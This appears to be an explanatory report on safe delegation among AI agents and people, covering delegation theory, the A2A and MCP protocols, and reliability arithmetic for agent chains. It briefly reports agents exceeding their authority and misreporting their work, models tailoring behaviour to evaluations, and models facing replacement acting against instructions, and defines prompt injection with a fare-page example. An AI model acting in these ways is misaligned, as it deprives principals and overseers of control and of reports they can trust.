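# Protocols for safe delegation among AI agents and people

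## What it means for one agent to hand work to another

Delegation means giving someone else a task together with the authority to carry it out. Clients delegate to lawyers and companies to contractors, and law and economics have long studied how delegation goes wrong. Since the mid-2020s, people have also been able to delegate to AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that take actions towards a goal, usually by calling software tools. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which could order groceries and book flights through a web browser. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task to its coding agent rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August.

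An agent can also delegate, perhaps to an agent that somebody else built and runs. A delegator hands over a task and a delegatee takes it on, and either may be an agent or a person. If the delegatee passes on part of the task, the hand-offs form a delegation chain. The chain runs from the principal, the person or organisation whose purpose the work ultimately serves, to whoever does the work. The agentic web is an internet on which agents with different owners find one another, exchange work and transact. A protocol is an agreed set of message formats and rules that lets independently built systems work together. Economists and lawyers use "agent" more broadly, for anyone who acts on a principal's behalf, such as a human travel agent.

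### A travel booking

A manager needs 12 members of staff at a meeting in another city. She asks her assistant, agent A, to arrange the travel within €9,000, or €750 each. A hands the flights to agent B, which another company runs. B hands fare search and ticketing to agent C, with which neither the manager nor A has any agreement. A also asks a person, H, to check the contract for the venue. A sensible division of knowledge, money and discretion would look like this:

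| Party | Part of the job | May know | May spend | May decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Sets the goal and the budget | Everything | Her company's money | Anything, including calling the trip off |
| A | The whole arrangement | Names, calendars, travel documents, budget, venue contract | Up to €9,000 on travel | Who does which part, and which itineraries suit the staff |
| B | Flights | Names, dates, airports, price limit | What A passes on: at most €750 a person | Airlines and routes, and whether to use another agent |
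| C | Fare search and ticketing | Routes, dates, price limit, the details a ticket requires | What B passes on, and only on these 12 people's tickets | Which of the matching fares to buy |
| H | Check of the venue contract | The contract, the meeting dates, the headcount | Nothing | Whether the terms are acceptable |

The manager's request contains almost none of this. It leaves open whether a 5 a.m. departure is acceptable, whether everyone must fly together, and whether A may use outside agents at all.

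### Why this is more than a tool call

When one program asks a currency service to convert €750 into dollars, the service has nothing to decide. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) reserves the word "delegation" for tasks more complex than such a subroutine. The distinction predates language models. *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998) argued that the notion of an agent, something that acts "on behalf of" another, needs a theory of delegation. It analysed delegation by how fully the delegator specifies the task, whether the delegatee may delegate further, and who keeps control.

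In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, a restatement published a year later, Falcone and Castelfranchi informally define delegation as one agent needing or liking another agent's action and including it in its own plan. The delegated task consists of an action and the state of the world that should result. In weak delegation, the delegator exploits what the delegatee would do anyway. Strict delegation requires an agreement in which the delegatee knows that the delegator relies on it and commits to the task.

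They then distinguish two extremes. In "pure executive" delegation, the delegator specifies the action completely. In open delegation, the delegator specifies only a result or an abstract action, and the delegatee works out the rest. They call the decisions left to the delegatee discretion. Some discretion is unavoidable, they argue, because the delegator usually lacks the local and current knowledge that the task requires. A cannot tell B which seats to buy before anyone has looked at today's fares. The difference between a tool and a delegatee is therefore one of degree, and "12 return flights, at most €750 each" is much closer to open delegation.

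Discretion also creates problems that tools do not. A well-meaning delegatee may do exactly what the delegator asked, do more, or reach the same result another way. C might move everyone to an earlier flight because it saves €40 per person. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the resulting clashes collaborative conflicts, and observe that the better a delegatee is at solving problems, the less passively it obeys. They deliberately leave out delegatees with goals of their own.

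Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for such departures from what users expected. They found 4,367 posts that described at least one, excluding cases where the agent was unable to do the job. They identified 23 categories of failure, including agents exceeding their authority and misreporting what they had done. The posts can't show how often agents fail, because people may be more likely to post about what annoyed or surprised them, and Reddit's users may not resemble everyone who uses AI agents. In a separate study, 73 experienced users judged concrete scenarios, and the failures they rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. These ratings don't measure how often users actually notice failures, but they suggest that a principal should not count on spotting the worst ones herself.

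Authority and responsibility move with the task as well. B cannot buy tickets unless A gives it some power to commit the manager's money. Responsibility is odder, because the delegator does not lose what the delegatee gains. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, make this exact. In a slightly simplified notation, let S(x, p) mean that x is responsible for bringing about the state of affairs p. If x is responsible for y's being responsible, two things follow:

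- S(x, S(y, p)) → S(y, p): the delegatee is responsible.
- S(x, S(y, p)) → S(x, p): the delegator is responsible too.

The first rule is a special case of a general axiom that whatever an agent brings about is so. Norman and Reed add the second as a separate axiom, based on the legal maxim that he who acts through another has acted himself. Applying the two rules twice to S(A, S(B, S(C, p))) makes A, B and C all responsible for the tickets. The second axiom is optional, and it is incompatible with a rival logic by Belnap and Perloff, in which the starting formula is false whenever x and y are different agents. It seems right for a delegation protocol, because without it A could escape its duty to the manager just by getting B to do the work.

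### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the general difficulty the principal-agent problem. The principal relies on someone who knows things she does not and may want something else. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this idea to software that delegates to software. Adverse selection is hidden information before the deal, as when B's owner knows how good B is at booking groups and A does not. Moral hazard is hidden action after the deal, as when A cannot see whether B compared forty fares or took the first one. Agency loss is the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one she got.

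In one worked example, a gold mine's owner cannot observe how hard her miner works. Hard work gives a two-thirds chance of a find worth $2,000 and a one-third chance of one worth $500, and slack work reverses the odds. On a fixed wage of zero, the miner slacks and the owner expects $1,000. If she promises him $100 for a $2,000 find, he does better by working hard. Expected output rises to $1,500, the expected bonus is about $67, and she keeps about $1,433. The bonus works even though she never learns how hard he worked, because it depends on the value of the find, which she can see.

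Researchers disagree about whether AI agents want anything of their own. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite controlled tests in which models tailored their behaviour to an evaluation, and they expect this to change once agents act for many different owners. Rauba and colleagues put more weight on simulations in which models facing replacement acted against their instructions. A protocol designer need not settle this question first. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that conflicting incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. A principal with the same information as her agent could, in theory, write a contract that keeps even a self-interested agent in line, but when their information differs, an agent that shares her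 aims can still do what she does not want. For example, B may aim for exactly the trip the manager wants but book a Friday evening return, because nobody told it that two of the staff must be home by noon.

When one AI agent delegates to another, each inherently lacks some of the information the other has. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and *SearchSwarm* (2026) treats this limit as a reason to delegate. Separate copies of an agent each work on a piece of the task and return condensed results, so the delegator does not see what a copy read but left out of its summary. Rauba and colleagues add that the delegator cannot interpret the other model's internal parameters and usually does not see its reasoning. The agent receiving the work can lack information too. In the experimental set-up of *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a first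 agent receives a task and may keep it, forward it unchanged, or forward an altered version with context removed or the purpose reworded. The second agent sees only the instruction forwarded to it.

Kolt draws on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of the American common law of agency, under which an agent must interpret its instructions reasonably, ask for clarification in some circumstances, tell the principal facts she would want to have, and act loyally for her benefit. These duties fairly describe what the manager would like from A. But Kolt points out that a duty to disclose what one knows is hard to apply to a system when nobody can reliably establish what it "knows".

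### When the delegatee is software

Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on AI agents as they do on people. The miner's bonus shows one reason, since a bonus for good flights would go to the company that runs B. The company may then improve B, but the payment itself would not change how B picks a fare this afternoon.

Software is easy to copy, so a delegator can put many agents on a job at once. But easy copying also weakens two ordinary safeguards, reputation and second opinions. One operator can create many seemingly unrelated agents to inflate a reputation. Agents from different sellers may also run on the same underlying model, so asking five of them about a fare could be no better than asking one. Tomašev and colleagues list both problems among the threats to a whole network of agents.

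Speed is the oldest of these worries. Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines could act so fast and irrevocably that people would lack the data to step in before the action was complete. C could issue 12 non-refundable tickets before the manager reads the first notification.

An AI agent's competence is uneven and hard to predict. Kolt notes that users often cannot tell beforehand whether a general assistant can manage a specialised business task. Tomašev and colleagues describe language models' planning as brittle and the models as prone to overconfidence when wrong. Skill at booking flights is decent evidence that a human clerk can also read fare rules well, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent can.

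Finally, text can mislead an agent. A language model receives its orders and its reading material in the same form, so a sentence on a fare page can work as a command. Prompt injection is text in an agent's reading material that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. Ordinary obedience poses a milder danger. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation studies for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If each agent in a chain from A to B to C complies with anything that breaks no fixed rule, a small misunderstanding can pass straight through. The researchers want agents to stop and query requests that are permissible but ambiguous in context, though they acknowledge that people who receive too many queries start approving them unread.

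### From a theory to a design

Protocols for handing out work predate the theory. In the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, an agent announced a task, other agents bid for it, and the announcer chose a winner. In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) trace later attempts to build a web of agents, first on shared agent platforms and then on web data with machine-readable labels. Neither reached the open web at scale. Petrova and colleagues attribute this more to the agents than to the network, because individual programs lacked the general reasoning that would have made the standards worth adopting. Language models changed that, and lighter standards followed. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) of 2024 connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) of 2025 lets agents find one another and exchange tasks.

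*Intelligent AI Delegation*, which came out of Google DeepMind in February 2026, is an attempt to say what such standards would need before strangers' agents could safely rely on them. Tomašev and colleagues define intelligent delegation as "a sequence of decisions involving task allocation" that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, sets clear roles and boundaries, makes the intent clear, and includes some mechanism for establishing trust between the parties. The definition covers people and AI agents on either side. They set five requirements:

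- Dynamic assessment: the delegator keeps estimating what a delegatee can do now, including its current load and its own sub-delegations, and does not rely on a reputation score alone.
- Adaptive execution: the delegator can change course, or change delegatee, in the middle of a task.
- Structural transparency: records let an auditor trace successes and failures to whoever caused them, and tell incompetence from malice.
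- Scalable market coordination: finding, comparing and trusting delegatees must work at the scale of the web.
- Systemic resilience: strict roles, bounded permissions and a diversity of delegatees keep one failure from spreading.

Delegation works like a market with unusually careful documentation. The delegator splits a job into pieces small enough to verify, invites bids, and weighs cost against speed, privacy and risk. The contract specifies in advance what evidence will show that the work is complete. The delegator then monitors the work, reassigns it if it stalls, and pays once it has verified the result.

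The framework from Tomašev and colleagues is a design proposal. They report no experiments, and they call their suggested extensions to existing protocols "merely illustrative". *AESP* (2026), which proposes an economic protocol for agents and maps its own components onto the framework, also treats the framework as conceptual work that leaves implementation open. Tomašev and colleagues base their premise, that today's methods would probably fail in an open economy of agents, on organisational theory and known weaknesses of language models. The premise is plausible, but the framework is not evidence that its remedies work.

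### The questions a protocol must answer

A task raises seven questions on its way from the principal to the final bill, and a delegation protocol needs an answer to each.

1. Whether to delegate. A could search for the flights itself, and handing them over costs time and exposes data.
2. What exactly to delegate. B has to guess at anything that A leaves out.
3. To whom. B's owner knows more about B's abilities than A does.
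4. With what authority. Some money and personal data must go to B, and B must know how much of either it may pass to C.
5. How to check the work. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities: the delegator checks, the delegatee checks itself, a third party checks, or nobody does.
6. What to do on failure. C may have bought nine tickets when the fare runs out.
7. Who pays, both for the work and for the mistakes.

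## What the protocols in use carry from agent to agent

A can already hand the flights to B using A2A. In A2A's terms, A is the client, which asks for work, and B is the server, which does it. A reads B's description of itself and sends a message. B opens a task, updates its state as the work goes on, and attaches the result. An article from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts the protocol, reduces A2A to four objects: the agent card (B's description of itself), the message, the task and the artifact (the result).

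The design assumes that A cannot see B's tools, memory, model or plan. A sees only the card, the task and the states the task passes through. This suits companies that would never show a customer how their systems work, but it also builds in the problem economists call hidden action.

### One hand-off, step by step

The agent card is a file in JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields. A can fetch it from a standard location on B's web domain or find it in a catalogue, or A's developers can supply it in advance. Under version 1.0 of A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a short card for B could look like this:

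```json
{
  "name": "Group Flight Booking",
  "description": "Finds and books return flights for groups",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "(address of B's server)",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
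  "skills": [
    { "id": "book-group",
      "name": "Book group flights",
      "description": "Books return flights for up to 50 passengers",
      "tags": ["flights", "groups"] }
  ],
  "signatures": [ { "protected": "(key details)", "signature": "(signature)" } ]
}
```

The card can also list the login methods that B accepts, and B may keep a fuller card for clients that have logged in.

Next, A sends a message. Its parts can be text, a file, a link to a file, or structured data. A might write "Book 12 return flights, at most €750 each" and attach the dates and airports as data. The protocol requires only a message ID, a label for the sender's role, and at least one part. In the specification's booking example, the client's whole request is "Book me a flight", and the agent has to ask where the client is flying from and to.

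B may answer a simple question with a message and leave it at that. For a longer job it creates a task and assigns the task's ID, which A cannot choose. The task then moves among eight states (a ninth value covers an unknown state):

| State | Meaning | In the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | B has acknowledged the task | B has the request for 12 flights |
| Working | B is processing it | C is comparing fares |
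| Input required | B has paused for more information | B asks whether a 5 a.m. departure is acceptable |
| Auth required | B has paused for permission or a login | B wants approval for non-refundable tickets |
| Completed | B reports success; final | B has returned 12 tickets |
| Failed | The task ended in an error; final | The airline's system went down |
| Canceled | The task stopped before completion; final | The manager called off the trip |
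| Rejected | B has declined the task; final | B does not serve that airport |

A can follow these changes by asking B repeatedly, by keeping a connection open, or by giving B an address to send each update to. If A loses its connection, it may miss some of the messages that accompany the updates, and B decides which messages to keep in the task's history. The specification therefore forbids relying on messages for critical information. For example, if B mentions only in a status message that the fare excludes luggage, A may never learn of it.

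Results belong in artifacts instead. When B has finished, A can retrieve a task object like this one:

```json
{
  "id": "task-7f3",
  "contextId": "trip-41",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED",
    "timestamp": "2026-11-02T14:20:00Z"
  },
  "artifacts": [
    { "artifactId": "tickets-1",
      "name": "Tickets",
      "parts": [
        { "data": { "tickets": 12, "total": 8640, "currency": "EUR" } }
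      ] }
  ]
}
```

That is €720 per person, which is within the budget. But A cannot tell from the object whether the airline has any record of these 12 people.

### What signing a card does

B's owner may sign the card, though the specification does not require it. The signing software leaves out the signature field and puts the rest of the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces. It computes a signature from this text using a private key that only B's owner should hold. A's software rebuilds the same text, gets the matching public key and checks the signature. If someone has changed "up to 50 passengers" to "up to 500" since the card was signed, the check fails.

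A valid signature shows that whoever holds the key signed exactly this card. To conclude that B's owner signed it, A also has to know whose key it is. The signature may come with an address for the public key, but a forger could sign a fake card with his own key and supply that key's address. A is safer if it keeps a list of keys it already trusts. The A2A Protocol specification makes such a list optional, and it recommends but does not require that clients verify at least one signature before they trust a card.

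B's owner can also sign a card full of exaggerations, so A can't rely on the signature to decide whether to believe the card. The signature covers only the card, and the task object and the tickets come back unsigned.

### Why an MCP call is a different job

C might use MCP to query an airline's fare database. The airline's MCP server lists its tools and the inputs each one accepts. C picks the fare search, fills in the route and date, and gets fares back. A request can be very small. The sample call in the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's release announcement of 28 July passes the word "otters" to a tool named "search".

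With that release, MCP became stateless. Each request carries everything the server needs to interpret it, so any copy of the server can answer. If the airline has to remember a half-finished booking, its server returns a reference number and C includes it in the next call. If a tool needs input partway through, such as confirmation that the price is acceptable, the server asks for it and C repeats the call with the answer attached. A server may ask a client for input only while handling a request from that client. This stops prompts from reaching users "out of nowhere", according to the project's notes on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

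In the usual MCP call, the caller, C, decides to search, reads the fares and decides what to do next. This resembles what Falcone and Castelfranchi call pure executive delegation. In an A2A task, B makes those decisions.

The boundary between MCP and A2A isn't sharp, though. MCP's official Tasks extension lets a server return a reference to a long-running job. The client then checks on the job from time to time and supplies further input. B's owner could offer the entire booking service as a single MCP tool, and B would then have as much discretion as it has under A2A. Tomašev and colleagues describe a delegator reaching another agent through an MCP server.

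### Which gaps remain

In February 2026 Tomašev and colleagues compared both protocols with the requirements of their framework and found gaps in each. A2A reached version 1.0 in March and a revision of MCP followed in July, but most of the gaps remain.

Their main complaint about MCP was that it defines what tools can do but has no policy layer, meaning no shared rules for who may use a tool and for what, and no support for deep delegation chains. The core protocol still lacks both. The Model Context Protocol (2026) change list for July has nine major and twelve minor changes, and none adds either. The authorisation changes mainly address a narrower problem, clients mixing up the login services they deal with. The closest the changes come to supporting chains is a convention for passing tracing labels along with a request. These could help an engineer trace a botched ticket purchase back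 to the manager's original instruction, but they don't limit what anyone may do.

Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension that the Model Context Protocol project lists as stable, lets a company decide centrally which MCP servers its users can reach. The manager's company could use it for A, but it would not give the company any control over B's dealings with C.

MCP's revision of November 2025 added incremental scope consent, according to *Supported Protocol Version*, a page for a software library that implements MCP. This lets a client begin with few permissions and request more when a particular call needs them. A second complaint from Tomašev and colleagues, that MCP's access is "binary", was therefore already too strong in February. They meant that a caller gets full use of a tool, with no built-in way to narrow the permission to reading only, for instance.

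The July revision gives companies another point of control. Every MCP request sent over the web must now name the tool in a header, a label on the outside of the request. A gateway, software that inspects traffic on its way in or out, can let a fare search through and block a purchase without opening the request. The revision does not add a common way to express a limit like "only these 12 people's tickets", so each server's owner still has to invent one. It adds nothing on reputation or liability, which Tomašev and colleagues also found missing.

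Their criticisms of A2A have held up better. They objected that a client would accept a task marked as completed without further verification. In version 1.0, B still declares its own work complete, and there is no state for "A has checked this and accepts it". A completed task also cannot receive more messages. If A finds the wrong name on the seventh ticket, it has to open a new task and refer to the old one.

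They also found no standard place for proof of completion, such as a digital signature or a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly, and there still isn't one. An artifact has fields for its ID, name, description and contents, and free-form metadata where B could put a signed receipt from the airline. But A's software would have to know beforehand where to look and what the entry meant.

The third gap is that A2A has no structured way for A and B to agree on scope, cost and liability before work starts. The settings that A can attach to a request cover things like file formats and notifications. B can reject the task or ask a question, and A can reply, so they can negotiate, but only in ordinary sentences, which Tomašev and colleagues consider too brittle for automation. For example, A and B might both agree to "€750 each" when only one of them thinks the price includes luggage.

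The gap on price is wider than they reported. They describe the agent card as a list of an agent's capabilities, pricing and verifiers, and suggest that a delegator could read many cards to decide how finely to divide a job. The card in version 1.0 has no field for prices or verifiers. A would have to ask B for its price, or find it in a description if B's owner had put it there.

A2A has one feature meant for chains. If C needs a permission that B can't give, C can pause its task in the "auth required" state. B can then put its own task for A into the same state, and so on up the chain until the request reaches someone who can grant it. But B's task object has no dedicated field for subcontractors, so A may not learn that C exists unless B mentions it.

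### Support and use

Google introduced A2A but no longer governs it alone. In *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 27 August 2026), the project announced that it had joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP. The project says the move protects A2A from control by any single vendor, which matters to a company deciding whether to build on a standard that a competitor started.

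According to the same announcement, over 150 organisations back A2A, though an organisation can back the standard without ever using it to send a task. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built support into their cloud services, and business software companies such as Salesforce and SAP use A2A to connect workflows across their products. The project also reports production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, but gives no figures for the number of agents or tasks, or for how often one company's agent hands work to another's.

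Even working implementations of A2A may support different versions. Version 1.0 renamed the protocol's operations and task states and replaced the card's single address with an ordered list, according to another Agentic AI Foundation article. A server must treat a request with no version label as version 0.3, which dates from July 2025. If A uses the old version and B accepts only the new one, the agents will fail to connect even though both owners can truthfully claim to support A2A.

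MCP's numbers are much larger, but they mostly count downloads. Its July announcement reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits for building with MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, puts the figure at more than 400 million, after a fourfold increase this year. Automated systems download the same code repeatedly, so neither figure can be turned into a number of users.

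Austin Parker of Honeycomb, a customer quoted in the July announcement whose company sells tools for monitoring software, reports that agents now make nearly 20% of the company's monthly interactive queries. That share is substantial, but it comes from a single company that was helping to promote a launch. It also concerns agents using a tool, so it isn't evidence of how often agents hire other agents across company lines, which is the kind of delegation between A and B.

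Because both protocols are in one foundation, their maintainers have less reason to let them become rivals. Others may still use different standards. China has a national standard on agent interconnection, and a company that works both there and elsewhere may need software to translate between formats.

### Where the rules of delegation should live

Tomašev and colleagues propose closing the gaps by adding fields to the protocols. One example is a "verification policy" in the A2A task object, where the delegator lists, before work begins, the evidence it will accept. For instance, A could demand signed ticket confirmations and name an independent agent to check them. A delegatee that could not supply this evidence would have to decline the job at the outset, so A would find out before any money moved.

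Another reason they want firm rules is that checking takes time and money, so an agent that skips it can undercut one that doesn't. They want governance rules to make certain checks compulsory for financial transactions and health data, however inconvenient the parties find them. A field that every agent understood would make such a rule much easier to write and enforce.

A2A's treatment of extensions supports their case. An extension is an optional addition with its own published definition, and an agent's card lists the ones it supports. If A asks for an extension that B lacks, B should ordinarily ignore the request and carry on without it. B can mark an extension as required, which means, under the definitions in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, that the client must understand and comply with it. A has no equivalent way to bind B, so B could ignore A's demand for signed proof and still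 follow the specification. A can protect itself by reading the card first and refusing to delegate to any agent that doesn't list the extension, but that protection depends on A's own software.

Most tasks, however, don't need these safeguards. A question about tomorrow's weather should not require an agreed standard of evidence. Tomašev and colleagues accept that strong proofs add delay and computation. They suggest lightweight delegation for routine work and a high-assurance service for critical jobs, which sounds much like making the safeguards an optional extension.

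New core fields would not take effect everywhere at once either. The A2A specification advises implementations to ignore fields they don't recognise, so an older agent could ignore a verification policy just as it can an extension. The delegating agent can require a version that includes the field, but it then loses access to every agent that has not upgraded.

A design mistake in the core protocol is also slow to undo once other people have built on it. MCP's maintainers first put Tasks into the core as an experiment. In July they moved it to an extension and redesigned it, replacing a request that waited for the result with periodic checks. They also marked three older core features for eventual removal, with at least twelve months' notice. Under A2A's specification, a feature can start as an extension and later move into the core, which lets developers find out what works first.

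A company can enforce some rules without agreement from anyone else. A2A leaves each server to decide what an authenticated client may do, and a gateway can enforce a company's own policy on the requests that pass through it. The manager's company could already cap A's spending without consulting a standards body. But its gateway handles only its own traffic, so it can't stop B from sending 12 people's passport details to C. B's gateway enforces whatever policy B's owner has set.

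A spending cap on one's own agent belongs in the surrounding software, but a limit that B must understand and pass on to C needs a shared format. It makes sense to try the format as an extension first, provided that A checks that B supports it before sending anything. The case for adding the format to the core protocol becomes much stronger once independent companies have used it successfully, because the main remaining problem is then that agents can ignore it.

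## Deciding whether to delegate a task

A could itself find the flights, buy the tickets and enter the passport details. B may do some of this better or more cheaply, but every part that A hands over gives another party a chance to make mistakes and see private data. A should therefore decide separately whether to delegate each part.

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that bear on delegation. Four of them do most to settle whether a task is safe to hand over. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result, and reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. Criticality is how much harm a failure would do. Contextuality is how much background the delegatee needs and how sensitive it is. The three parts of the flight booking differ on all four:

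| | Fare search | Ticket purchase | Handling passports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can A check it? | Yes for a quoted price, less easily for "the cheapest there is" | Yes, with the airline | Only partly: A cannot see whether B kept copies |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, by searching again | Often not, if the tickets are non-refundable | No, once the details leak |
| Harm from failure | Some lost time | Up to €9,000 and a missed meeting | Possible identity fraud against 12 people |
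| Data that must go along | Routes, dates, price limit | Names and a means of payment | Passport numbers and dates of birth |
| Sensible choice | Delegate | Delegate, with approval before payment | Send only what the airline requires, and only at ticketing |

A task that is easy to verify may still be unsafe to delegate if it can't be undone, because a check is then useful only before the action. The airline can confirm a booking in seconds, but that is too late if C has already bought 12 non-refundable tickets for the wrong Tuesday.

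Tomašev and colleagues describe "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent keeps splitting a job until someone can verify each piece, and delegates only pieces that can be verified. A might replace "find good flights" with "list the return fares under €750 that arrive before 10 a.m." This works well for the search but doesn't help with the passports, because A can't confirm that B deleted the data, however it divides the job.

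### When doing the work oneself is cheaper

To delegate a task, A has to find B, agree terms, write the request and check the result, and A's reasoning about these steps uses computing power. Tomašev and colleagues call all this work the delegation overhead. It creates what they call a complexity floor. Tasks below the floor are so short, predictable and unimportant that delegating them properly isn't worth the overhead.

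In money terms, delegation pays when

price + overhead + (f_B × L) < own cost + (f_A × L)

where f_B and f_A are the chances that B or A makes a mistake that nobody catches in time, and L is the loss if that happens. Suppose A could look up one fare for €0.20 of computing, while B charges €0.05 and the overhead is €0.30. A should do it alone. For 12 people leaving from five cities, A's own cost might be €6 against B's €1.50, and the overhead would grow much less, so delegation wins easily.

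The loss term changes the answer for purchases. If the 12 tickets cost €8,640 and are non-refundable, each extra percentage point in the chance of undetected failure adds about €86 to the expected loss, which is more than any plausible saving on computing. A should buy the tickets through B only if B is at least about as reliable as A, or if B can do something A can't, such as book a group fare.

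Besides doing the task itself, A can choose among several kinds of agent. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish a sub-agent whose abilities the delegator knows fully, an outside agent that has earned its trust, and one it has never worked with. Overhead and uncertainty usually rise in that order.

### How failures add up along a chain

Suppose each hand-off independently has a 95% chance of success, and a job succeeds only if all its hand-offs do. A job with three hand-offs then has an 86% chance of success (0.95³), and a job with ten has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰).

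Now add a check that catches 80% of failures, followed by one retry. A hand-off succeeds at once 95% of the time. In another 4% of cases (5% × 80%) the check catches a failure, and the retry then works 95% of the time:

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988

| | One hand-off | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| Check and one retry | 98.8% | 96% | 89% |

Most of the remaining failures are ones the check missed, so a second retry would raise the ten-step chain's success rate to only 90%. A check that caught 95% of failures would raise it to 95% with a single retry.

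These figures assume that the check never rejects good work. They also assume that failures are independent, so that a failure at one point does not change the chance of a failure at another, and a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. Failures among AI agents are often not independent, because many agents run on the same model or on models with similar weaknesses.

### What shared models do to the arithmetic

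In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested whether agents fail independently. They ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another, and scored each agent with fixed rules rather than a model. When both agents were copies of one small model from the company Mistral, both failed on 90% of the tasks where either did. Giving the second agent a different model significantly weakened the link between their failures. Choosing that model from a different company brought no further detectable improvement.

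Shared failures don't hurt every arrangement. For two agents that must both succeed, Bhardwaj and colleagues show that

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + Cov(h₁, h₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the agents' success rates and the covariance is positive if they tend to succeed and fail on the same jobs. A plain chain then does better than multiplication suggests. In the extreme case, ten agents that all fail on exactly the same jobs succeed together 95% of the time, not 60%.

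Checks and retries help only if they succeed where the first attempt failed. Suppose a retry on the same model works only 10% of the time on jobs that the model has already failed. The hand-off's reliability then rises from 95% to just 95.4%, and a chain of ten hand-offs succeeds 62% of the time instead of 89%. A checker with the same blind spots as the worker also adds little reliability, because it approves the mistakes it would have made itself.

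Using a different model would only partly fix this, because some jobs are hard for every model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well models read a teammate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Three copies of a Claude model were all wrong at once 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. But a statistical model predicted a ratio of 3.8 to 11.2 just from some teammates being harder to read than others. A mixture of four Claude models jointly misread a teammate in 7.5% of cases, compared with 9.0% for copies of the strongest one.

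Models from rival companies also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to agree more when they were wrong. If that pattern holds, checking with a second model will catch a smaller share of mistakes as models improve.

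Communication can also make agents more likely to succeed or fail together. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), agents that worked in a chain or debated often did so more than agents that answered separately, especially on factual questions. Agents can also share a source as well as a model. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) focuses on this problem. If C and its checker read the same outdated fare list, giving the checker a new model won't correct the error, but querying the airline might.

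### When several agents beat one

The chain arithmetic treats each agent's success rate as fixed. Dividing the work can change those rates, since each agent has a smaller job but sees less of the whole task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured the net effect in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave each arrangement the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget.

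They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work and checks it. Members of a decentralised team debate among themselves, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and some direct discussion. The percentages below are changes relative to the single agent's score:

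| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
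| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

The average change was −0.3%, but this hides differences between tasks. In the financial task, separate agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations at the same time, and a coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the object in three steps. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did necessary work.

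Fare search probably resembles the financial task, because agents can search different airports separately. Choosing the final set of flights is closer to the planning task, because each choice limits the next when everyone has to arrive before the meeting and the total must stay under €9,000. On this evidence, A might well delegate the search but should choose the flights itself.

Coordination also took more rounds of reasoning. A single agent averaged 7.2, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. With a fixed budget, the extra rounds leave less for the work itself. The single agent achieved about three times as many successes per unit of text processed as the centralised team.

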